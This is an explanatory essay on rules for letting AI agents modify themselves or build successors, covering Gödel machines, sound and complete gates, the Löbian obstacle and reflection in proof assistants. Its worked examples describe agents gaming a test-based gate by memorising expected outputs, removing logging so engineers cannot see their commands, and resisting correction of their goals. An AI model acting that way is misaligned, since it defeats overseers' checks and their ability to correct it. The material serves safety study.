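# Criteria for allowing AI agents to modify themselves or build successors

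## What does it mean to license a change an AI agent makes to itself?

Self-modification is a change that an AI agent makes to its own workings. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. It reads files, runs code, calls other software and uses the results to decide what to do next. Most present-day agents are built around a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to produce more text. Some agents can also build other agents to continue their work. Anyone who runs an agent that can do either needs an acceptance rule, which states the conditions under which a proposed change goes ahead. An early proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, lets a program rewrite itself only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is beneficial. Later proposals accept probabilities or test results instead of proof.

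For a long time this was a question for theorists, but two developments in 2026 made it a practical one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and people still set the goals. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on two new models, included a chapter on AI self-improvement. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is "the first model we are deploying externally that meets the High threshold" for that ability. AI systems now do, or are rated able to do, a good part of the work that redesigning themselves would take, though neither report shows an agent doing so without people.

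### Rewriting itself and building another

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) treats an agent's rewriting of its own code as a kind of building. It models self-rewriting with agents "whose decision systems will approve the construction of highly similar agents". An agent that rewrites itself determines which program will run next, and that program will do the same things whether it replaces the old one or runs on another computer. A rule for deciding whether to build a given program can therefore also be used to decide whether to become it. The word "successor" covers both a separate new agent and one that replaces the old agent through self-modification.

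Replacing an agent with a changed version is in one respect riskier than having it build a successor alongside itself. An agent that builds a successor remains afterwards and may notice a mistake, but after a replacement only the changed agent and the people outside are left to notice one.

Such agents may have a property called "tiling", which means that the agent does not want to change some feature of its design in its later selves or successors, so the feature repeats like a pattern on a floor. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) explains "tile" in terms of "license": an agent tiles if it can license the construction of successors similar to itself. A license here is the verdict of a decision rule, not a legal permission, and in the theoretical work the agent itself applies that rule.

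It is not always clear what counts as a change. In the online discussion of the tiling paper, one commenter remarked that any agent that takes in information modifies itself all the time. Another replied with the example of a Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, which changes what is written on its tape at every step while following a fixed table of rules. Similarly, a calculator can store a new number without changing how it handles numbers. But the same commenter granted that some machines read their rules off the tape, and agents that run on language models are an extreme case. A line in such an agent's notes ("always empty the temporary folder first") is both stored text and a rule of conduct. Whoever sets up the acceptance rule decides which parts of the agent it covers, and the other parts change without approval.

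### Four levels of change

The shallowest change is to the prompt or memory file that the model reads before each task. An agent that broke a database because it skipped a backup might add a reminder to back up first. A person can read the new line in a few seconds.

Tool code is a deeper layer, made up of the programs around the model, such as the search function, the file editor, or the loop that controls when the agent stops. Yin, Wang and colleagues argue in *Gödel Agent* that components people design and fix in advance prevent an agent from exploring some possible designs. Their framework therefore lets agents improve themselves without a predefined routine.

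The next level is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A system called A-Evolve-Training worked at this level. It tried different ways of training a 30-billion-parameter model, used each round's results to plan the next, and raised the model's test scores slightly over four cycles, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, which relays a Live Science report. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubted that this points towards full self-improvement, since programs that get better through feedback have existed for decades.

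At the deepest level, an agent designs and trains a new model and hands the work over to it. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could do this fully autonomously, and says the field has not reached that point.

Changes at every level are about equally easy to undo, provided that somebody kept the old copy and notices the fault in time, but changes to weights are harder to inspect. A reviewer can read a changed prompt and, with some effort, a changed function, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its new weights. Rules for changes to weights therefore have to rely on tests of behaviour much more than rules for changes to prompts do.

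### Incumbent, candidate, gate

All four levels share one form, which *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) expresses in symbols. An agent's weights and code together are a finite string of bits, so one can treat the agent as a program and give it a number. Let p be the current agent (the incumbent) and q the proposed changed version or new agent (the candidate). The gate is a procedure V that takes both and returns V(p,q) = 1 for "replace p with q" or V(p,q) = 0 for "keep p". The paper requires V to be automatic and to always finish with an answer. Proof checkers, test suites and AI reviewers fit this description. The paper's mathematics doesn't cover human reviewers, but they too compare an incumbent with a candidate and answer yes or no.

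The form does not restrict where q comes from. Often p itself proposes q, and p may have a good deal of information about how V works.

Moser and colleagues judge the gate against a score J, where J(p) is how good agent p really is at what its designers care about. J need not be computable. A candidate q is an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, meaning that V(p,q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p) for every p and q. It is complete if it accepts every improvement, meaning that J(q) > J(p) implies V(p,q) = 1 for every p and q.

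| | q is an improvement: J(q) > J(p) | q is not an improvement: J(q) ≤ J(p) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate accepts: V(p,q) = 1** | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance (the gate is not sound) |
| **Gate rejects: V(p,q) = 0** | Missed improvement (the gate is not complete) | Correct rejection |

Either error is easy to avoid if the other is ignored. A gate that rejects every change is sound, because it never accepts a bad one, but the agent never gets better, while a gate that accepts every change is complete but offers no protection. A developer's report that a safeguard stopped every harmful change in a trial therefore means little unless we also know how many good changes got through.

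The definitions are strict in two ways. They apply to every pair of programs, so a single wrong acceptance in a million decisions makes a gate unsound. They also don't count a change as an improvement if it leaves the score unchanged, so a sound gate must reject a tidier version of the same code. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

Which error to risk depends on the consequences of each. Rejecting an improvement loses the gain it would have brought, but someone can propose it again later. After accepting a change that makes the agent worse, the next candidate only has to beat that worse agent. If the change damaged the part of the agent that represents its goals, later decisions may go wrong as well.

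In his post introducing the tiling paper, Yudkowsky worries about how such risks add up. He argues that each change should not add a sizeable, independent chance of catastrophe to the total. If every change independently has a one in a thousand chance of ruining the agent, the chance that at least one of a thousand changes ruins it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. He concludes that average performance on a set of test problems is the wrong standard for changes that could be catastrophic. His claim covers only certain kinds of change, and his example is changes to the code that interprets the agent's goals. It would be odd to hold every reworded prompt to the same standard.

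### A coding agent and its test suite

Nobody can compute the true score in general, so a gate has to use a measurable substitute, called a proxy score. An invented example based on SWE-bench shows how the two scores can differ. In SWE-bench, as Anthropic describes it, a model receives a real codebase and a real bug report and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests.

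Suppose a company has an agent that repairs bugs in its software. The agent's true score is the share of all the bugs it will ever face that it properly repairs without breaking something else. The company cannot know this score, because most of those bugs do not exist yet and some of the damage will surface only months later. So it gives the agent 100 old bug reports, each with its own tests and a ten-minute limit, and uses the number of bugs repaired as a proxy score. The gate accepts a candidate if its proxy score is higher than the incumbent's, which is 70.

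One candidate scores 78 because its better search code finds the relevant files more often, and the gate correctly accepts it. Another also scores 78, but only because its memory file now holds the expected outputs for eight of the stored tests. The gate wrongly accepts this candidate, which does slightly worse than the incumbent on new bugs. A third candidate can fix difficult bugs that the incumbent always failed to fix, but it works slowly, exceeds the ten-minute limit on many reports and scores 66. The gate wrongly rejects this improvement.

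The gate accepted every candidate with a higher count and rejected the one with a lower count, so it is sound and complete for the proxy score but neither sound nor complete for the true score. Any guarantee about a gate is relative to some score. UA.News mentions the same difficulty in its account of the research on AI-directed training, where a system may raise its test scores by exploiting weaknesses in the tests or by selecting favourable results.

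Anthropic uses a gate of this general kind. An automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change to the company's codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. When the company ran the reviewer on earlier changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the gain is real, but the reviewer is far from sound because it would have let the other two thirds through. The one-third figure doesn't show how close the reviewer is to being complete, since a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all of the bugs.

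### What a rule may ask of the candidate

So far "improvement" has meant better repairs. An acceptance rule may require more, and it helps to distinguish three conditions. The task condition is that the candidate is better at the work than the incumbent. The goal condition is that the candidate's choices tend to bring about the same things as the incumbent's. The correction condition is that people can still see what the agent is doing, stop it and change it.

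Much of the theoretical literature is about the goal condition. Part of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling pattern is that an agent's offspring have goals similar to its own, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, look for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can change either their policy, which determines what they do in each situation, or their utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent that changes only its policy keeps the same goal, though it may pursue it better or worse than before, whereas changing the utility function changes the goal itself.

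The coding agent example shows that a candidate can meet one condition and fail another. One candidate might repair 85 of the 100 bugs but now aim for closed bug reports instead of working software. Both aims lead to the same repairs on the stored reports, so the number of repaired bugs doesn't reveal the change. This candidate meets the task condition but fails the goal condition. Another candidate might also repair 85 bugs and still aim for working software, but have rewritten its logging code to save time, so that the engineers can no longer see which commands it ran. It meets the task and goal conditions but fails the correction condition.

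The goal and correction conditions can conflict. If the company gave its agent a slightly wrong goal, a successor that keeps the goal exactly also keeps the mistake, and an agent that insisted on keeping its goal would refuse to let its makers correct it.

Developers have begun to talk about correction. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI, in an essay of November 30, 2026, proposed that AI systems should pass successive capability thresholds only with sufficient safeguards in place, and that the criteria for the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Correction also requires that people be able to act on what they see. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Jack Clark of Anthropic asked for tools to verify that the work of AI systems is correct and in line with human intentions, which is closer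 to the task and goal conditions combined.

Folding all three conditions into the true score, J, would leave a single number to compare. This works for much of what people care about, because J can reward any behaviour. However, the impossibility proof of Moser and colleagues concerns scores that depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. Two coding agents may behave identically on every input even though one has clear, commented code and the other has code that no engineer can follow or safely alter. Both would receive the same score, so enforcing a rule that demands readable code requires examining the code itself.

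## Should an agent have to prove that a change is an improvement?

The Gödel machine is meant to avoid accepting changes that aren't improvements by requiring a proof before each rewrite. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) works out this rule for a program that can rewrite all of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed self-referential formal statements in 1931.

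A proof, in the strict mathematical sense used here, is a list of statements in a formal language. Each statement is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check the proof line by line.

### The program and its axioms

The machine runs only once, from time step 1 to T. Its memory s holds its inputs, its outputs and its program p. The initial program has two parts that run at the same time. One is a problem solver that interacts with the outside world, and it can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is the proof searcher, which looks for ways to improve the machine.

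A utility function u defines the goal. In the standard version it is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward received as input at step t, and E_μ is the average over the environment's possible behaviors, weighted by a probability distribution μ. Designers can choose another function, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average, as long as they can write it in the formal language.

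The machine also starts with axioms. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory. Others cover rewards and costs, what is known about the environment, the utility function, and the initial contents of the memory, including the initial program. The rest are the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling. Schmidhuber points out that a program can contain a full description of itself because it can include code that prints that same program.

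### From proof search to rewrite

The searcher tests small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, because going through all proofs in order of length would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Each technique has a prior probability P, and in phase i of the search it may run for 2^i × P steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 in phase 10. If some technique is good at finding proofs, the searcher takes at most a constant factor longer than that technique would alone, though the constant can be enormous.

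A technique can add a line to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which make it impossible to insert a false step. Another instruction stores a program in a variable called switchprog. This program would carry out the rewrite, so running it turns the incumbent into the candidate. The gate is an instruction called check(), which looks at whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem" about the current switchprog:

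u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Switchbit is a bit of memory that starts at 0, and the symbol ⊕ means "the same memory, but with this bit set as shown". The left side is the expected utility of running switchprog at time t₁. The right side is the expected utility of leaving the program alone, so that it keeps working and searching for other rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. If enough time remains, check() sets switchbit to 1 and hands control to switchprog, and no other instruction can do either.

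### What "globally optimal" means

The right side of the inequality includes the value of whatever the searcher would find later. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point per step. Its searcher finds a rewrite that earns 2 points per step but deletes the searcher. The rewrite would earn 2,000 points, compared with 1,000 for the current code. If the searcher, left running, would find a 3-point rewrite after 100 steps, carrying on is worth 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 points, so the target theorem for the 2-point rewrite is false. If it would find the 3-point rewrite only after 700 steps, carrying on is worth 700 × 1 + 300 × 3 = 1,600 points, and the machine should take the 2-point rewrite now. A gate that compared the 2-point rewrite only with the machine's current earnings would accept it in both cases.

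This comparison is the basis of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem. If designers can state u formally and the axioms do not contradict each other, then every rewrite that passes check() is "globally optimal" in the sense that starting it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is that if waiting were worth more, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

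The claim is narrower than its name suggests. The new program may not be the best possible one, because a far better program that the searcher would never find adds nothing to the value of waiting. The result depends on the chosen utility function, axioms and initial searcher. It concerns expected utility, so an optimal rewrite can still turn out badly, and the machine may never find a rewrite. The axioms can also be consistent but misdescribe the world, in which case the inequality holds only in the world they describe.

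Both sides of the inequality cover the rest of the machine's life, so they also include every later rewrite that the new program would make. Schmidhuber concludes that this rules out a first change that would allow destructive ones later. Löb's theorem raises the separate problem of whether a machine can prove such things about a successor that relies on proofs of its own.

### A rewrite that passes and one that cannot

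In Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof, the initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, in a world where the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point each time it presses a lever, the most any step can earn. The proposed switchprog takes one step to run and then presses the lever at every step, so switching now earns 999 points. If the machine waits, it earns nothing in this step, and any later rewrite also takes at least one step, so it can earn at most 998. The machine doesn't have to work out exactly what waiting is worth, because this upper limit is already below 999. For the same reason, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the short time the rewrite takes.

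Suppose the machine receives even numbers of a hundred digits and must report whether each is the sum of two primes, with a heavy penalty for a wrong answer. Its present code searches for the two primes every time. A candidate replacement answers "yes" at once. Most mathematicians believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but no one has proved it. If they are right, the candidate is much faster and never wrong. But the machine cannot adopt it without a proof that covers all hundred-digit even numbers. Checking them one by one would take longer than the machine's lifetime, and its axioms may not be strong enough for a general proof. The machine also cannot rely on the conjecture being very likely true, because it assigns probabilities to events in its environment, not to unproved mathematical statements.

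Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements that cannot be proved from its axioms, and that a real machine must also ignore those whose proofs don't fit into its time and memory. If the axioms are true, every change the gate approves is an improvement as measured by u, but like any gate that requires proof, it misses infinitely many improvements.

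He also allows a relaxed rule with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change that provably does no harm. The relaxed rule can accept a tidier version of the same code, which the strict rule rejects.

### Changing the goal and the axioms

The machine may also rewrite its utility function but, as with any other rewrite, it must first prove that the change is better according to the present function. Suppose a proposed function awards a million points per step for doing nothing. The change would score very highly under the new function, but check() uses the old one, under which an idle machine earns nothing, so the change fails. A new function can pass if it serves the old goal, for example because it is quicker to compute and leads to the same choices.

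The machine can also change its axioms. In Schmidhuber's example, it adds theorems that follow from the old axioms, or replaces the old axioms with those theorems, to shorten later proofs.

The axioms are stored in the same rewritable memory as the rest of the program. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that only the machine's own evaluation of changes protects the axioms, and argues that an unconditional safeguard has to be outside the program, where the program cannot write.

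### Are such proofs within reach?

Ten years after the proposal, nobody had built a complete Gödel machine. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Steunebrink, a co-author of Schmidhuber's, described an implementation as work in progress. One obstacle, according to *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), is that the machine must prove not only that a rewrite is beneficial, which is already hard, but also that it is better than whatever further search would find next.

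Learning systems make this harder still. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, note that formal proofs are hard to get when noisy observations are the only evidence of how well a system works. The coding agent's better search code, for example, raised its score from 70 to 78 repaired bugs. To prove that this code will help with future bugs, the agent would need axioms that nobody knows how to write, about bugs that do not exist yet and about how a language model with billions of weights responds to the files it reads.

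Schmidhuber replies that important mathematical results, such as the four colour theorem, already depend on automated proof search, and that humans and machines face the same limits where a proof is hard to find. He adds that small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. For example, if an agent's fridge is empty at 8 p.m. and the shop closes at 8.30, the agent needs only to show that leaving now is better than staying hungry, and it can plan the route later.

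Automated provers have also become much better since 2003. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that its larger model solved 90.4% of the problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated mathematics problems, with up to 32 attempts at each and a chance to correct its errors. But those problems come with the axioms and the statement to prove already written down, and the coding agent has neither. The appeal to shared human limits is also weak, because human engineers test the better search code and adopt it without waiting for a proof.

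Proof suits changes whose effect follows from the code alone, such as a faster routine that always returns the same output as the original, but not most changes to learned behaviour. Zhang and colleagues find that practical self-improving systems have dropped the proof requirement and rely on statistical estimates or test results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, uses benchmark scores.

### When the axioms are wrong

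Even when an agent can find a proof, the proof is only as reliable as its premises. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that for agents in the physical world "logical certainty is an illusion". To infer anything about future observations, an agent has to assume prior probabilities for the environments it might be in, which Hibbard regards as arbitrary. It must also assume that its memory is reliable. He concludes that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, and that agents that require such proofs are too inefficient to behave intelligently. He proposes estimating and minimizing the risk of failure instead, for instance by letting an agent act only once the estimated errors in its model of the world fall below a set threshold.

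The point about memory applies to the Gödel machine, which has an instruction that reads part of its memory and adds the contents to the proof as a theorem, without further justification. If a fault has flipped a bit in that part, the machine adds a false statement to the proof.

Schmidhuber responds to doubts about proof in an uncertain world by pointing out that the axioms can be probabilistic. They can state that the environment follows some unknown distribution from a set M, and the machine can then prove statements such as "this input will arrive within so many steps with a probability above 99.8%". He extends the idea to faulty hardware, where each theorem holds only with some probability. He thinks this may be the most realistic version.

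This answers the complaint that proof requires a predictable world, but the proof still depends on assumptions. Suppose the real lever in the example breaks after 100 presses, while every distribution in M has it working forever. The proof that 999 exceeds 998 is still valid, so the machine deletes its searcher, earns 100 points and then presses a broken lever for the rest of its lifetime. A larger M that included breakable levers would guard against this, but the proof would then have to hold for those cases too, and might not exist. A valid proof does rule out mistakes in the reasoning from the axioms to the conclusion.

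### The utility function as written

Even if the machine's axioms are true, its proof shows only that a change is better according to the utility function it was given. The optimality theorem holds for "any formalizable utility function", including bad ones. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between proving that a change raises a stated utility and proving that the agent can now solve problems that were beyond its resources.

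If the company in the coding example defined u as the number of closed bug reports, the agent could give a valid proof for a rewrite that closed reports without fixing any bugs. If u assigned no value to logs, the agent could prove that removing its logging code saves time and so raises u. Under the relaxed rule, it could remove the logs even if this saved nothing. Schmidhuber's assurance that the machine will not adopt a bogus utility function depends on the present function being right, since check() would also use that function to evaluate any correction to it.

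## Why can an agent not simply prove that its successor reasons soundly?

A Gödel machine can rewrite itself only if it has a proof that covers everything that follows the rewrite, including the new program's later decisions. If the new program also decides by proof, the current program must prove that the new program's proofs will be reliable. A theory is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions, and it is sound if everything it proves is true. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent cannot prove that a successor using the agent's own theory reasons soundly. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

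### An agent that acts only on proof

Their agent has a theory T and a goal G. Suppose it manages a company's computers, and G is the statement that nothing ever overwrites the customer file. T contains arithmetic and a description of the computers. Before taking an action, the agent must find a proof in T that G holds if it takes that action. If it finds no such proof, it shuts everything down. Unlike the Gödel machine, it doesn't rank its options, so any action with a proof is good enough.

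Some successors are easy for an agent to approve. If the proposed program copies a customer file to a second disk and then stops, the agent can check the program line by line and prove that the file survives. Approval becomes difficult when the successor will make its own choices in situations the agent has not worked through.

The successors worth building are more capable than the agent itself, so the agent cannot predict all their decisions. Someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess program could play those moves and would be just as strong. We can still expect the program to win, because we know that it looks for winning moves. The Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, generalizes this: an agent must be able to approve a more capable successor from the general character of its decisions, without knowing the particular decisions.

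The same problem arises within a single agent. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute. The player cannot know in advance what it will think, but it would not bother thinking longer if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to any theory T that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. By the theorem, for any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. So T can prove that its own proofs of a statement would be correct only if it already proves that statement.

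For example, T proves that 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4". But if T cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture, it also cannot prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", although anyone who trusts T would accept that implication.

The proof of the theorem uses Gödel's methods to construct a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". The proof assumes that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

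1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because arithmetic is enough to check a finished proof.
2. L and "T proves L" together imply φ. So if T proves L, then T proves φ.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
4. Combined with the assumption, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves L, then φ".
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
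6. By line 2, T proves φ.

If φ is a false statement such as 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a theory of this kind is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency.

### The obstacle line by line

Suppose the incumbent considers a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. For each action b the successor might take, let S(b) be the statement "if the successor does b, then G holds".

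1. The incumbent may build the successor only if T proves that G will hold if it does so.
2. The incumbent does not know which action the successor will take, so T has to prove S(b) for every b.
3. The successor's code allows it to do b only after it finds a proof of S(b) in T. The incumbent can read this code, so T proves "if the successor does b, then T proves S(b)".
4. To get from line 3 to S(b), T must also prove "if T proves S(b), then S(b) is true".
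5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves S(b).

The general argument therefore doesn't help the incumbent, which must instead prove, for each action, either that it is safe or that the successor won't take it. That requires the detailed foresight that, under the Vingean principle, the incumbent won't have. If the successor might install a database program that the incumbent has never examined, the incumbent can't conclude that the installation is safe just because the successor would first require a proof that the program won't damage the customer file.

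This argument applies even if the successor is an exact copy of the incumbent. The incumbent will act on its own proofs but cannot approve another agent that does the same.

Adding the missing statement to T as an axiom doesn't help. The new theory proves that T is sound but not that it is sound itself, so the problem returns for a successor that uses the new theory. If the axiom also covers the new theory, Löb's theorem applies to every statement, so the theory proves everything, including that overwriting the customer file preserves it. A gate that relied on this theory could accept any candidate.

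Moser and colleagues place this work beside their proof that no automatic gate is both sound and complete, and describe the two dangers as inconsistency and conservatism. But the two results have different causes. Their proof concerns a gate that must judge every possible program, whereas the Löbian obstacle appears even with a single candidate, which the current agent may have designed to be as easy as possible to analyse.

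### A chain of weaker theories

An agent can vouch for a theory weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic together with the description of the computers. T₁ is T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and T₃ adds them about T₂. If T₀ is sound, so are the others. A chain of agents might then run as follows:

1. The first agent uses T₃. It can approve a successor that uses T₂, because line 4 of the argument is now one of its axioms.
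2. The second agent uses T₂ and can approve a successor that uses T₁.
3. The third agent uses T₁ and can approve a successor that uses T₀.
4. The fourth agent uses T₀. It has no axioms that vouch for proofs in T₀, so it cannot approve another agent of this kind.

Designers could start from a theory with a million levels, but they would still have to fix the maximum number of generations in advance. Each generation also loses some reasoning power, which is odd for a supposed improvement. The second agent, for instance, cannot prove that T₂ is free of contradiction, although the first could.

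Some proof software already uses such levels. The proof assistant Nuprl, a program that helps people write and check formal proofs, has a rule for concluding that a statement is true because it is provable. Each use of the rule has a numbered level, and the proof it relies on may use the rule only at lower levels.

### Putting off a task forever

An endless sequence of theories might seem to be all the chain needs. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found one in which each theory proves that the next is free of contradiction. The axioms of theory n state that theory n + 1 is free of contradiction unless the number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Presumably no number does, but without this exception the theories would be contradictory.

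Consistency is enough for goals of the form "this never happens". If the forbidden event did happen, a calculation of the events up to that point would show it, and a theory that also proved "never" would contradict the calculation. Consistency is not enough for goals of the form "this happens eventually", because no finite calculation refutes them. For those goals, each theory would have to prove that everything the next theory proves is true.

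An agent that trusts whatever its successor proves runs into the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button but can do so on any day. Each day it waits if it can prove that a later version of itself will press the button, and otherwise presses it. On Monday it reasons that on Tuesday its successor will either press the button or have proved that someone will press it after Tuesday. Because it trusts the successor's proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button in either case, and it waits. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday, and no agent ever presses the button.

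Every agent has then proved something false. Thanks to the escape clause, the endless sequence of theories can be consistent and still allow this argument every day. In the formal model in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, naive approaches either let an agent put off an important task forever or prevent it from justifying obviously safe rewrites. The finite chain avoids the paradox because its last agent can't rely on a successor and has to press the button itself.

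### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe parametric polymorphism, a method that keeps the countdown but lets every agent use the same theory. The name comes from programming, where it refers to code that works on many types of data without change. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. It also has axioms of this form: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

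Suppose the incumbent must prove that the customer file will be safe for κ steps, and its successor uses the same theory and acts only on such proofs. From the axioms, the incumbent concludes that the file will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The handover takes one step, which the incumbent can check directly, so the file will be safe for the required 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument. Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because a proof about κ supports only a conclusion about κ − 1.

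Someone outside the theory can interpret κ as any number. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so everything the theory proves holds for 0. The axioms are therefore true when κ is 1, so everything the theory proves also holds for 1, and so on for any number of steps.

The agent itself cannot conclude that the file will always be safe, because its theory can't prove that κ is greater than 0. The method also suits only goals that can be counted down. If κ is 0, "the file is safe for κ steps" is trivially true, but "someone presses the button within κ steps" is false, so the theory can't prove it.

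### Reflection in a proof assistant

These constructions existed only on paper until Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a related one in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). They reasoned in one copy of the logic, the outer copy, about a formal description of the same logic, the inner copy. They wanted to prove, in the outer copy, statements of the form "if the inner copy proves φ, then φ is true". According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar and his collaborators had already defined within HOL what it means for HOL to prove something.

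Their argument uses an existing theorem, which shows that whatever the inner copy proves holds in every model of it, meaning every structure in which its axioms are true. They then constructed a particular model in which inner statements mean the same as their outer counterparts. About 1,800 lines of code do this automatically for a given statement.

Gödel's theorem still applies, so the outer copy needs the extra assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to be reached by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The inner copy cannot use the same assumption. To trust inner proofs that assume n such cardinals, the outer copy has to assume n + 1.

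One application of the method is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and every later version it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system's gate accepts v only with a proof that, for every t, Safe(t, v) holds if there are t nested cardinals. Saying that the first version is safe for three updates means that every version its gate accepts is safe for two. The gate's proofs show this assuming two nested cardinals, and the outer logic needs a third to establish that those proofs are sound. Each extra update requires one extra cardinal, so the same argument works for any number of updates.

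Fallenstein and Kumar call the method model polymorphism. To cover any number of updates, they need arbitrarily long nests of cardinals. These follow from the much stronger assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists, which they note is not uncommon in set theory. The guarantee then depends on a claim about infinite sets that has nothing to do with files or updates and that the system cannot test. Designers who accept this claim can cover any number of generations with one gate, and the gate itself can change.

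Fallenstein and Kumar did not build a self-replacing system. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) noted that the proof checker did not seem to exist as a runnable program within HOL, and found it hard to predict how much the methods would achieve in practice.

### Why not attach a safety proof to every change?

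Engineers who verify software may find all this unnecessary, since they routinely prove things about complicated programs. An agent could choose candidates that are easy to analyse and refuse any modification without a proof of safety. It would lose little by rejecting the few changes that are safe but unprovable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent already accepts only modifications that come with a proof of safety. If the proof must show that the new version will be safe for the rest of its life, it must also cover the modifications that version will later accept. People outside can argue that these will be safe because each will come with a proof, but the agent can't make that argument about proofs in its own theory. This is a problem even when the agent only replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It can prove that both routines return the same lists, but not that the new version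 of itself, which will go on making decisions by proof, will keep the customer file safe.

Designers can require a narrower proof. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a simple restriction for their operating system. Each update needs a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and a separate check confirms that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged. The designers then need to establish only once that the checker is sound. The faster sorting routine would pass. But no update can improve the replacement mechanism, and every later version inherits any fault in it.

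Milawa, a theorem prover, instead lets users replace its entire proof checker if they prove that everything the new checker accepts was also provable with the old one. This doesn't require a proof that the old checker is sound, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. The new checker can be much faster, but it can't prove anything that the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could remove this limit by requiring a proof that the new checker is sound.

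The objection is therefore right about a large class of useful changes. An agent that keeps its gate fixed, or changes it only in ways that accept nothing new, can improve a great deal without proving that it can trust itself. The objection fails for agents that are free to redesign their own standards of proof. The people who build the first version cannot examine the millionth, which far more capable versions may have designed. If they rely on the principle that each version builds only safe successors, the first version must be able to rely on it too. Demski and colleagues make the related point about tiling in general that a desirable property rarely persists by itself, because every other property used to show that it persists must persist as well.

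### Proofs of limited length

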